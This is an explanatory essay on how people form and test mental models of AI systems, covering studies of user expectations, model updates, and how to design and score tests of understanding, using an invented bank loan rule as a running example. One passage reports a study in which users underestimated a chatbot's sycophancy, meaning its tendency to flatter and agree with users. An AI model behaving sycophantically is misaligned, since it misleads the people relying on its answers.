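A language-model assistant accepts almost any request, so a user can try only a tiny fraction of what it might do. To predict the rest, many people use what they know about other people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) finds that people treat an AI's failure at a task humans find easy, or its success at one humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. That would be reasonable when judging a person, but ChatGPT, in the paper's example, passed a course from a business degree and failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". In laboratory experiments, this habit distorted people's beliefs about an AI and could lead them to make poor choices about whether to use it.

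Similar tasks can mislead people too. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually spot one, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that language models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that would be easy for any person who understood it. In the experiment behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

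It is less clear that these beliefs change what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people used a diagram-generating tool, and the researchers planted errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Difficulty did have some effect on how well people expected the tool to perform, so they may have formed the expectations that Dreyfuss and Raux describe without acting on them.

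People can also predict the direction of a model's behaviour correctly but misjudge the amount. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people predicted a chatbot's character from its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how it answers. Their predictions rose and fell with the chatbot's actual behaviour on all fifteen traits that the researchers could analyse. But they tended to overestimate the desirable traits, and they underestimated its sycophancy (how much it would flatter and agree with users).

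Even people who predict a model's answers well may misjudge how much it will help them. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) expected AI to save time on 18 of 24 tasks. AI saved an average of about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no time on easy ones. Knowing more about AI may not correct such misjudgements. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* reports a study in which 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from a law school entrance test, half of them with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were no better at judging how well they had done with its help, contrary to what the researchers expected.

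Telling people where a system fails is more promising than waiting for them to notice. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) grouped the questions in two datasets and found some groups that were large enough, and that a language model got wrong often enough, to be worth teaching. People who learned these patterns got better at anticipating the model's errors, but the benefit did not show up in how accurately they and the model answered questions together. Measuring only joint accuracy would therefore have missed what people learned.

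*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail improved people's performance when they worked with it to classify reviews and birds, but not satellite images.

### When the system changes

People learn how a particular version of an assistant behaves. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on how well they met various requirements. Most results stayed the same or improved from one version to the next, but 22.9 per cent got worse. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not mention. This is a problem for experienced users, because someone who has always received skimmable answers has no reason to ask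 for them.

A user's sound conclusion about how a deployed chatbot behaves can stop holding within days because the chatbot has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to several chatbots every day for a month and found at least three shifts that coincided with identifiable events. Claude Sonnet 5 answered differently on exactly the days when it said its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January. Mistral's answers changed mid-month, when its chat interface also changed. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out.

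*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes how, after an update, users tend to keep relying on the system where the old version was reliable, and the joint performance of person and system drops. Performance recovers as users learn how the new version behaves. The article warns that "update opacity", the difficulty users have in seeing what an update has changed, can prolong this recovery. Some users may also defer to the new version simply because it is the latest.

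Announcing that a model has changed at least gives people a reason to start testing it again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and suggests that switching to a new model may lead people to explore again. These people knew they had switched, but users get no such signal when a chatbot changes under the same name. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new releases, recommends that companies keep established models available during a transition where possible. That would also let people compare how the two versions respond to the same request.

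The bank's clerk could run a check like this in a few minutes. She would keep a short list of invented applicants, including applicant C, and enter them again after every update. Suppose she has learned from C to encourage low earners who have been in their jobs for a long time, and the bank then stops counting years in the job. C's score falls from 12 to 2. The check would show her the change before her customers discovered it. Without it, she would keep encouraging people like C to apply, and they would be refused.

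## Writing test questions that tell the three kinds apart

The kind of understanding a test can detect depends on its questions. The clerk keeps her list of invented applicants to check whether the bank's system has changed. A colleague could use the same list to test the clerk by hiding the decisions and asking her to predict them. But if everyone on the list is a high earner with a clean record, she can get every answer right without knowing any of the system's weights.

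### Deciding what a question is about

A question can test whether someone understands an explanation, one output or the whole model. Timo Speith urged his colleagues to distinguish between these three in a talk at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. He had looked at 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating XAI systems, many with overlapping or ambiguous names. *Explainability in Focus*, the seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, includes his talk.

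Suppose A is looking at the chart of her attributions. "What does the −3 next to 'years in job' mean?" is about the explanation, so it tests none of the three kinds of understanding. If the bank falsely told A that it refused her because she rents her home, she could understand that explanation perfectly and know nothing true about the rule. "Would the bank have approved you without the missed payment?" is about one output, so it tests local understanding. "How does the bank treat people with three missed payments?" is about the model, so it tests global or functional understanding.

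A test in *Conversational Explanations* (2025) measures only how well people can judge explanations. Participants saw five images and chose which of three image classifiers would be most accurate on new ones. All three classifiers had made the same decisions about the five images, so only their explanations differed, and the researchers had picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. Someone who chose correctly could evidently judge which explanations made sense, but might still be unable to predict how any of the classifiers would label a sixth image.

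Questions like this are a useful preliminary check, because someone who misreads a chart can't learn much from it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, recommends them for that purpose and classes them separately from questions about the model.

A question's topic is also separate from the task it sets. Speith, Crook and colleagues, in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024), treat understanding as a set of abilities. According to *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), these range from recognising something to designing it. Predicting is one of these abilities, and it isn't specific to any one of the three kinds of understanding.

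### What each type of question can show

The table lists the main types of question. "Enough" means that a person with only that kind of understanding could answer correctly without guessing.

| Type of question | Which understanding is enough | What a right answer does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output with the explanation in view | Sometimes none, if the explanation includes the rule | That the person could do it without the explanation |
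| Predict an output from memory | Any kind for an ordinary case; global for an exception | Why the system gives that output |
| Say what changing one feature would do | Functional for the direction; local or global for the amount | That the person knows the cut-off or the exceptions |
| Rank the features | Local for one decision; global, or often functional, for the whole system | How the features combine |
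| Say what would have changed an output | Local for that case; global for any case | That the person could answer for someone else |
| Spot a faulty output | Global for a breach of the rule; functional, plus facts about the case, for a bad decision | What caused the fault |
| Describe or draw how the system works | Global for a complete account | That the person can apply it |

Predicting an output, which researchers call forward simulation, is among the most common tasks in Rong and colleagues' survey. Anyone who can multiply can predict every loan decision if the formula, the cut-off and the exception are on the screen. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that being able to replicate a process does not necessarily mean understanding it, and cites the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book,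 without understanding the language.

Most explanations leave the person more to work out, but she may still learn to use them without learning how the system works. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether one short stretch held a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked the stretch that supposedly mattered, and people had to work out what to look for there. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more, with the band still visible.

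When the band was in exactly the right place, people averaged 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. When asked what the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named peaks or valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two named no feature of the curves. Baer and colleagues suggest that these 11 had learned to use the coloured band without forming an accurate idea of the AI's rule, or that they couldn't put what they knew into words, but one written answer per person isn't enough to tell which.

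Questions asked after the explanation is taken away test what people have retained from it. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of an AI. Some saw no explanation and the rest saw one of three kinds. People who saw counterfactual explanations with a range of values for each feature, instead of a single value, estimated the true prices better than people who saw no explanation. The researchers then removed the AI's price and the explanation, and also asked people what the AI would predict. No group did this significantly better than another.

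Röber and colleagues count the earlier result as improved understanding of the model. That is generous, because the question was about the price of the house and the AI's estimate was on the screen, so people may have learned only how far to adjust that estimate. Only the later question, about what the AI would predict, concerned the model, and the explanations made no detectable difference to the answers.

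Correct predictions from memory may come from prior knowledge rather than from the explanation. An experienced loan officer who has never seen the bank's rule will predict most of its decisions, because she would have made the same ones. Baer and colleagues prevented this by using meaningless curves. With a real system, the examiner can ask for predictions before showing any explanation, as Hong and Roth did, and can include cases where the system's decision would surprise a sensible person.

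Questions about changing one feature can be very easy. Almost anyone will say that a higher income helps. Saying how many points it adds is harder, and whether it changes the decision depends on the applicant. An applicant with an income of 10, two missed payments and five years in the job scores 20 − 6 + 5 = 19. Another missed payment would take off only 3 points and leave her far above the cut-off, but the bank would now decline her. The question "What would one more missed payment do?" tests knowledge of the exception when it is about her, but tests very little when it is about almost anyone else.

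A question that asks people to rank features often has more than one right answer. In the loan formula, missed payments have the largest weight, then income, then years in the job. Compared with the average applicant, A lost most for her years in the job, then for her income, and least for her missed payment, which is the reverse order. So a test writer who asks "Which feature matters most?" needs to specify whether that means the effect of one unit of a feature or the feature's effect on A's score, and in the second case, whom A is compared with. It also helps to include a feature that the system doesn't use, such as housing, because people tend to assume a system has information it lacks. Rong and colleagues mention a simpler version, in which people only say which features the model uses. It suits models too complicated for anyone to simulate.

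An examiner who asks what would have changed an output has to make sure that general knowledge isn't enough to answer correctly. "An income of 20" is a correct answer for A, but anyone who knows that banks prefer high incomes could give it. Asking for the smallest sufficient income is much better, because the answer, 4.5, requires knowing how far A fell short and how much income counts. The examiner can also ask about someone with three missed payments, who would be refused a loan at any income. "No amount would be enough" should therefore be an option every time, including when it is wrong.

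A faulty output can be one that breaks the system's rule or one that follows the rule but is a poor decision. If the bank's computer approves an applicant with four missed payments, it has broken the bank's rule, but only someone who knows the exception can be sure of that. If it declines a high earner whose three missed payments all date from a stay in hospital, it has followed the rule and probably made a poor decision. Recognising the poor decision takes some idea of what the rule is for and some knowledge of the applicant, so a person who knows a lot about borrowers can do it well while knowing hardly anything about the system.

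A person's description of the system can reveal mistakes that their predictions do not. Schrills and Franke point out that a count of correct predictions does not show which part of a mental model is wrong. They distinguish three kinds of error: missing something relevant, including something irrelevant, and connecting the right things wrongly. For the loan rule, examples would be leaving out the exception, adding housing, and thinking that a long time in the job cancels missed payments altogether.

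Schrills and Franke propose having people build the system's rules from lists instead of writing an essay. Each rule has a condition that makes it relevant, a condition the case must then meet, and an effect on the outcome. Because the researchers design the system, they can count the correct, missing and wrongly connected parts. This makes answers easy to compare, though the lists also give people ideas they might not have had.

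Free descriptions avoid that problem but have others. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) reviews ways of finding out what people believe about a system, including asking them to teach it to an imaginary person or draw it as boxes and lines. People differ in how well they express themselves, and drawing such diagrams takes practice. A fluent description may also have been memorised, so the auditor who recites the formula should still have to use it to work out a decision.

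### A short test on the loan rule

Seven questions are enough to distinguish the three kinds of understanding. The test assumes that people answer from memory, with pen and paper for the arithmetic, and that someone with local understanding of A's case thinks the bank scores everyone the same way. Someone with global understanding should get every question right.

| Question | Right answer | Likely answer with functional understanding only | Likely answer with local understanding of A only |
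|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income 6, no missed payments, three years in the job. Approved? | Yes (15 points) | Yes | Yes |
| 2. What is the lowest income that would have got A the loan? | 4.5 | A guess | 4.5 |
| 3. A returns after two years in the job, but her income has fallen to 3.5. Approved? | Yes (6 points) | Probably no | Yes |
| 4. Applicant C: income 1, no missed payments, ten years in the job. Approved? | Yes (12 points) | No | Yes |
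| 5. Applicant D: income 10, two missed payments, five years in the job. Approved? | Yes (19 points) | Could be either | Yes |
| 6. Applicant B: income 10, three missed payments, five years in the job. Approved? | No (16 points, but the exception applies) | Could be either | Yes |
| 7. Someone has four missed payments and no years in the job. What is the lowest income at which the bank would approve her? | No income is high enough | A guess | 9 |

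Question 1 separates nobody, which is why it comes first. A person who gets it wrong has probably misunderstood the task.

Questions 2 and 3 are about A. Someone who has learned a list of changes from the bank's letter may be able to answer question 2 by repeating the list. Question 3 combines a change that raises the score with one that lowers it, so answering it requires knowing how many points each is worth. A person who knows only the usual pattern sees a lower income and a missed payment still on record, and will probably expect another refusal.

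The question about applicant C identifies people who rely on the usual pattern. A person who understands A's case well can get C right by assuming that the same points apply, though she has no proof that the bank applies them to C. That assumption is wrong for applicant B. She calculates 20 − 9 + 5 = 16, which is 10 points more than B needs, and confidently predicts an approval.

B would be a poor question without D. People who know only that missed payments are bad may well predict correctly that the bank will decline B, but for the wrong reason. D differs from B by a single missed payment, so they will probably predict that the bank will decline her too, and be wrong. People who think a high income is always enough will predict that the bank will approve both. Apart from people who guess, only those who know that the bank's cutoff is three missed payments will get both answers right.

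The figures should be new to the person taking the test. If the clerk learned about the exception from a printed example with an income of 10 and three missed payments, she may recognise B instead of applying the rule. An applicant with an income of 9, four missed payments and three years in the job would test the same thing. That applicant scores 18 − 12 + 3 = 9, and the bank declines her. Question 7 should come last because its right answer hints at the exception, and people should not be able to go back and change their answer about B.

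All seven questions can be answered without functional understanding. A person who has learned the rule with its labels removed could pass them all once told which number was which, without knowing what the rule is for. Testing functional understanding requires a question about purpose. For example, the test could ask which figure the manager should check to see whether the rule is achieving its purpose: the share of applicants it approves, the share of approved applicants who repay, or the time it takes. Most people will guess correctly that the bank cares about repayment, so a right answer is weak evidence that they learned this from an explanation. The question would be more informative for a system with a less obvious purpose.

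Someone who has got B right still needs to be asked about A, because she can learn the exception as a pattern without knowing the rest of the rule. A clerk who has watched thousands of decisions may have noticed that nobody with three missed payments ever gets a loan. She would answer questions 5, 6 and 7 correctly without knowing how the bank weighs income against years in the job. The questions about A are a way to check that she also knows the weights and the cut-off. Anyone with global understanding of a rule this small can work out individual decisions, so failing those questions is good evidence that something is missing. Nobody could work out by hand the output of a model with thousands of weights, so for such a model an examiner might ask only for the direction of a change, or let the person use a tool and see whether she knows what to try.

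### Why unusual cases do most of the separating

A question can distinguish two mental models only if they lead to different answers, and usually they lead to the same one. For example, a person who knows the loan formula but not the exception would be wrong about only 25 of the bank's last 1,000 applicants.

If an examiner picks 20 of these applicants at random, the chance that none of the 25 is among them is about 0.975²⁰, or 60 per cent. In more than half of such tests, someone who had never heard of the exception could get full marks. Even with 100 random applicants, the chance of missing all 25 would be around 8 per cent. An examiner who deliberately chooses B can test for the exception with one question.

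The same principle applies to multiple-choice questions. Block and Ragan describe a study in which physics students saw a problem and chose which of several others they would solve most similarly. The researchers had picked the alternatives so that a student's choice showed whether she was looking at surface details or at the underlying formulas. An examiner at the bank could offer three versions of the loan rule: one complete, one without the exception, and one that also uses housing. Each wrong version would correspond to a particular mistake.

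For a system that is too complicated to read, the examiner has to search for useful cases:

1. Write down the usual pattern as a simple rule, such as "approve people who earn at least 4 and have no missed payments".
2. Run this simple rule and the real system on a large number of past and invented inputs.
3. Collect the inputs on which they disagree.
4. Choose most of the questions from these, and add a few on which they agree.

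The first step could use the loan formula without its exception in place of the simple pattern. The search would then find people like B instead of people like C. The choice depends on which mistake the examiner wants to detect.

A test of only odd cases would be unfair to the branch clerk, who deals mainly with ordinary customers, and a low mark for failing on B and C would be misleading. The questions should resemble her customers when they test whether she can do her job, but not when they test what kind of understanding she has.

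A test case can also be too unusual. Asking about an applicant aged 14 with 40 years in the job would not separate people in any way that matters, because the bank will never see such an applicant. B is a better choice because 25 people like her applied.

### How the same score can come from different reasoning

Even well-chosen questions record only people's answers, and people can reach the same answer in several ways. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim's *Rules or Weights?* (2026) studied how people reason with two common kinds of explanation: "weights", a formula like the bank's with a number for each feature, and "rules", a decision tree. Both were surrogates for a small neural network that used six features to classify either mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or wines as good or poor. The classes were labelled only "Type 1" and "Type 2", which made it harder for people to rely on what they already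 knew.

In the forward task, people predicted the network's output. In the counterfactual task, they changed one feature to make the network give the other output. The researchers first listened to 24 students think aloud as they did both tasks, and identified seven strategies.

| Task and explanation | Strategy | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, weights | Approximate calculation | Multiplied values by weights roughly and added up the largest results |
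| Forward, weights | Feature attribution | Judged by eye whether each value was high or low, and remembered which way it pushed |
| Forward, rules | Traversal | Followed the tree's questions from the top |
| Counterfactual, weights | Inverse calculation | Worked out how far the total was from the cut-off and divided by a feature's weight |
| Counterfactual, weights | Inverse feature attribution | Moved an influential feature until the change felt big enough |
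| Counterfactual, rules | Threshold crossing | Moved a feature past a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Counterfactual, either | Availability heuristic | Repeated a change they had made earlier |

"Feature attribution" here is the name of a mental shortcut, not of the explanations that go by the same name. Inverse calculation is how someone who knows the loan formula would find the income that A needed:

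extra income = points short ÷ weight on income = (6 − 5) ÷ 2 = 0.5

None of the students did this once the explanation was out of sight. One said he would "probably not calculate everything". Inverse feature attribution still worked from memory, because it needs only a rough sense of which features matter and in which direction.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then gave 40 rounds of each task to 340 people online. Some learned from weights, some from rules and some from a mixture, and they could see the explanation in only some rounds. The explanations agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the examples, so a person who followed one perfectly in the forward task would have got about one answer in ten wrong.

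The tree helped people mainly while they could see it. For mushrooms, people who had learned from the tree predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs correctly with it in view and 63.9 per cent without it. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. People who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without them. Neither explanation was better overall. People predicted wine outputs from memory more accurately after learning from weights (72.3 per cent against 63.9), but they predicted mushroom outputs with the explanation in view more accurately after learning from the tree (78.7 per cent against 65.6).

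In the counterfactual task, people who had learned about wine from weights succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for those who had learned from the tree. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. The researchers conclude that counterfactual questions are inherently harder because people have to reason backwards. That is plausible, though raw scores exaggerate the difference in difficulty if a random change to one feature succeeds less often than a random guess between two outputs. People could also reason correctly from the explanation and still fail, because an answer counted as a success only if the network's output changed, so a low score may result from a flaw in the explanation.

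To study the reasoning behind the scores, the researchers built a computer model of a participant, which they call CoXAM. It has three parts. A memory stores the weights or the tree's questions, and is more likely to retrieve what it has used often and recently. A decision process turns the evidence for each output into a choice, and is quicker and more accurate when the evidence is clear. A controller chooses a strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes:

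value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost of time × expected time

After the researchers adjusted CoXAM's settings to fit each person's answers, its scores in the forward task were close to people's average scores, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points across 12 combinations of data, explanation and viewing condition. In the counterfactual task, the typical error was about 5.5 points. CoXAM generally fitted individual answers better than simpler models did, but for people who learned about mushrooms from rules, a plain copy of the tree fitted slightly better after an adjustment for its smaller number of settings.

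This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had fitted CoXAM to the same people whose averages it reproduced. They also inferred the 340 people's strategies from their answers rather than observing them, and a different set of strategies might fit those answers as well.

With that caution, the simulations show that a score can reveal little about the strategy behind it. When CoXAM used weights to change the network's output for wine, inverse calculation, which involves working out the shortfall, succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time. Inverse feature attribution, which involves going by feel, succeeded 50.3 per cent of the time. An examiner who saw only those scores could hardly tell the two strategies apart. In the forward task, the better strategy depended on the data. Judging by eye beat rough arithmetic for wine (73.3 per cent against 48.1), but rough arithmetic did better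 for mushrooms (62.7 per cent against 52.8). A person could therefore do well on one test and badly on another while reasoning the same way in both.

CoXAM also suggests that people who had learned from rules repeated an earlier change in about 43 per cent of the counterfactual rounds. Repeating a change was the least successful strategy, but it was quick and sometimes worked. On the loan rule, someone who answers "one more year in the job" to every counterfactual question will be right about A but wrong about the applicant with an income of 2, one missed payment and no years in the job, whose score would rise only from 1 to 2. An examiner can catch this habit by choosing applicants who need different changes.

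Asking people for their reasons reveals more about their understanding than predictions alone. Block and Ragan suggest combining predictions with confidence ratings and a chance for people to explain their answers. Two people may both predict that the bank will decline B, but one writes "three missed payments is the limit" and the other writes "she has missed too many payments for the income she has". They are using different rules, and under the second rule the bank would approve B if she earned more.

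## Running the test and scoring it

Suppose the bank has written a leaflet about its loan rule and wants to know whether it teaches new loan officers how the rule works. The officers read it and then predict 15 out of 20 decisions correctly. They may have learned this from the leaflet, but they may also have known a lot about lending already, or guessed well. To find out, the bank can run the test in this order:

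1. Try the questions on a few people and fix whatever confuses them.
2. Divide the officers at random into two groups.
3. Ask both groups to predict some of the bank's decisions before they learn anything about the rule.
4. Show both groups the same past decisions, and give only one group the leaflet.
5. Take the materials away and ask everyone to predict decisions about new applicants, half of them approvals and half refusals.
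6. Ask how sure they are of each answer.
7. If the officers will have to remember the rule, test them again some weeks later.

### Making the comparison fair

The group without the leaflet shows how much people learn from the decisions alone. Many XAI studies have no such group and only compare different kinds of explanation. Rong and colleagues point out that one kind will always come out best in such a study, even if it is no better than giving none. They also suggest comparing explanations with random ones, which can show whether people benefit from an explanation's content or merely from having something to study.

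Testing people beforehand shows how much they already knew. The bank can then calculate what the leaflet added:

effect of the leaflet = (after − before, with the leaflet) − (after − before, without it)

If the officers with the leaflet improve from 11 right answers to 16, and the others improve from 11 to 13, the leaflet's effect is 5 − 2 = 3 answers. Without the second group, the bank would credit the leaflet with all five additional right answers.

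The two rounds should use different applicants, in case officers remember their earlier answers. One set may be harder than the other, so half of each group should start with one set and half with the other. The test also has to leave room for improvement. An officer who scores 18 out of 20 beforehand can gain only two points, so an easy test can make a good leaflet look useless.

Piloting the test can prevent a wasted experiment. Mindlin and colleagues piloted theirs on 80 computer science students, using a model that predicted diabetes. Some students looked up the medical terms online or guessed, and they struggled to remember numerical thresholds that varied between patients. They also had trouble applying what they had learned to randomly chosen test cases. For the main study, the researchers switched to a model that predicted income, mostly from categories such as occupation, and used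 test cases closer to those people had learned from. These changes made the test fairer to beginners, but success on close variations of a familiar case is weaker evidence that someone understands the whole model.

The groups must also be large enough. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. With 30 per group, the same calculation gives about 11 points. People's scores varied more than the researchers had assumed, which made one of their main comparisons inconclusive.

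### Telling knowledge from luck

If 14 of the 20 test cases are approvals, an officer who always answers "approve" scores 70 per cent without knowing anything about the rule. An officer who guesses at random, but says "approve" 70 per cent of the time, averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. With ten approvals and ten refusals, both strategies average 50 per cent.

Sometimes the test has to keep the natural mix of cases, for instance because the bank wants to know how officers will do on an ordinary day. It can then average the scores for the two kinds of case:

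balanced score = (share of approvals predicted correctly + share of refusals predicted correctly) ÷ 2

Someone who always says "approve" gets 100 per cent of the approvals right and 0 per cent of the refusals, which averages to 50 per cent. With only six refusals, though, one lucky guess on a refusal adds more than 8 points, so equal numbers of approvals and refusals are still better.

Even on a balanced test, some people will do well by luck. Twenty answers can be right or wrong in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, all equally likely for someone who is guessing. At least 15 answers are right in 21,700 of these, or about 2 per cent.

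| Right answers out of 20 | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|
| 12 | 25% |
| 14 | 6% |
| 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 0.6% |

A score of 60 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a particular officer has learned anything. Fifteen right answers are fairly good evidence, but if 200 people guessed every answer, about four of them would get that many. An examiner who wants to identify who has learned the rule should require a higher score or retest those who pass.

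Confidence ratings help to separate knowledge from luck, and they also reveal mistakes that people are likely to act on. For each prediction, officers can say how sure they are, from 50 per cent for a pure guess to 100 per cent for certainty. The examiner then compares the ratings with the results:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers right

An officer who averages 85 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Two officers may both predict that the bank will approve applicant B, who has three missed payments. If one is 95 per cent sure and the other is guessing, the second will probably check before telling a customer. Some studies described in *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) asked people only how confident they were overall that they understood the system. An overall rating would not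 show which mistakes an officer was sure about.

A later test matters more for loan officers, who have to remember the rule at work, than for applicant A, who can reread the bank's letter. Most single-sitting experiments don't show how long understanding lasts. The typical participant spent 26 minutes on Mindlin and colleagues' study and about 12 on Baer and colleagues'. The retest should use new applicants and include both groups, because the officers will have seen more decisions in the meantime. It should also test their knowledge again instead of only asking how they feel about it, because confidence can grow without knowledge, as it did among the nurses who worked alongside a robot.

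### Whether people learn more by asking questions

Mindlin and colleagues used several of these precautions to compare two ways of presenting the same explanations. Their random forest predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group received a report with all the explanations for each case, while the other chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. The explanations covered the most and least important features, what would reverse the prediction, what would keep it the same, and what would happen if one feature changed.

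The study had three phases. Participants first predicted the model's output for several people, with no information about the model. They then studied other cases with explanations, and after each one predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the person. Finally, they again predicted the outputs for the people from the first phase, without help. High and low incomes were equally common in this test.

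The researchers adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the cases with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version assumes that:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. If her ability is one unit higher, her chance is 73 per cent, and if it is one unit lower, 27 per cent. The method estimates everyone's ability and every question's difficulty together from the answers. If everyone answers the same questions, this version ranks people the same way as a count of right answers. It helps when people answer different questions, because a count would make someone who is given hard ones look worse than she is.

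The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the dialogue group did significantly better in the final test (p = 0.004). Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would beat a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half (50 per cent would mean no difference). During the learning phase, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the altered cases.

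Readers of the report who did well at the start also tended to do well at the end, and participants often kept their original predictions. Many may have continued to rely on their own ideas about who earns a lot. In the dialogue group, those who improved most asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing a single feature. That doesn't prove these questions helped, since keener participants may both ask more and learn more.

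The study's main weakness is that the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 participants they recruited, 53 of whom had used the dialogue and 54 the report. They excluded people who did not finish, failed attention checks or went through the study unusually fast. They also excluded anyone who, in the final test, gave "Work Life Balance" as a reason, a made-up feature they had added that never affected the model's predictions. Some of those who cited this feature may have been careless, but others may have misunderstood the model, which is what the test was supposed to detect. If one format produced more of these misunderstandings, excluding the people who had them would distort the comparison. It would be safer to report the results with and without these people, and to publish the exclusion rules in advance.

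The study also had no group that saw the model's predictions without explanations, so it can't show how much more either format taught people than the predictions alone would have. It is still reasonable evidence that the dialogue taught people more than the report did.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

Baer and colleagues tested whether people understand a system better when its explanations have higher fidelity, which they call correctness. In their experiment with wavy curves, they added a peak or a valley to a randomly wandering line that already had bumps of similar size, so people needed the coloured band to know where to look. Because the added feature could appear anywhere, the band's position did not give away the answer. The researchers used their own rule in place of an AI, so they knew exactly where each band belonged.

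The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to four groups. One group always saw the band in the right place. For the other three, they shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right stretch. All four groups had the same practice, the same test and the same question about what the AI used.

| Correctness of the band | Average score | People who named the right pattern |
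|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Scores were clearly lower at 70 per cent correctness (by 14.6 points) and 55 per cent (by 16.5 points) than at 100 per cent. They were also clearly lower at 70 than at 85 per cent, by 8.1 points. The 6.6-point difference between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of nearly 15 points to a slight gain. Between 70 and 55 per cent, the researchers found no significant drop and could rule out a drop of ten points or more.

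They interpret this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that the 70 per cent group scored only about 4 points above guessing, so the 55 per cent group could not have done much worse. The same difference in correctness might matter in an easier task. The drops from 100 to 85 and from 85 to 70 per cent were also similar in size, which fits a steady decline as well as a threshold.

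With a fully correct band, the average score was 69 per cent, but few people scored near it: some predicted very well and others hardly better than chance. With less accurate bands, fewer people did well, and at 70 and 55 per cent accuracy nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right. Anyone who runs such a test should therefore report how many people reached a high score as well as the average. A bank that needs every loan officer to know the rule, for example, could see a good average even if half of them were guessing.

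Every group saw a band, so the experiment can't show whether a misplaced band is worse than none. Its percentages measure only how far a band has shifted sideways, so they can't be used as a standard for other explanations.

### Why people's own ratings are not enough

Asking people whether they understand the system is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be unreliable. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 40 per cent of those whose explanations were 70 per cent correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of those whose explanations were 55 per cent correct, although both groups predicted little better than chance. Among those who saw fully correct explanations, 59 per cent agreed.

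Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including the one about understanding. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.83 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations between the ratings and people's scores averaged no more than 0.24. They were higher in the group with fully correct explanations, from 0.28 to 0.43, but mainly because of a relationship among people who already predicted well. Users of a real system usually can't tell whether its explanations are correct, so they can't tell when to trust their sense of understanding.

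Ratings can also fail to show a real improvement. Mindlin and colleagues' dialogue group did better on the final test than the readers of the report but did not rate their understanding any higher. The people who improved most had often asked what would happen if one feature changed, yet they rated the explanations they got in reply the least useful. A designer who relied on these ratings might have removed the explanations that helped these people most.

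Across the literature, explanations seem to improve people's sense of understanding more reliably than their actual understanding. Rong and colleagues list eight papers in which explanations improved people's ratings of their own understanding and three with mixed results or no clear benefit. When understanding was tested, eight papers found an improvement and seven found no benefit or a decline in at least some conditions, with four papers counted in both groups. These counts don't account for the size or quality of the studies. One of the eight favourable results for ratings also comes from Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment, in which people's ratings fell once they had to use what they had learned.

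People may also mean different things by the same rating. One loan officer may give herself five out of seven for knowing that missed payments count against an applicant, and another may give herself the same rating for knowing all three weights.

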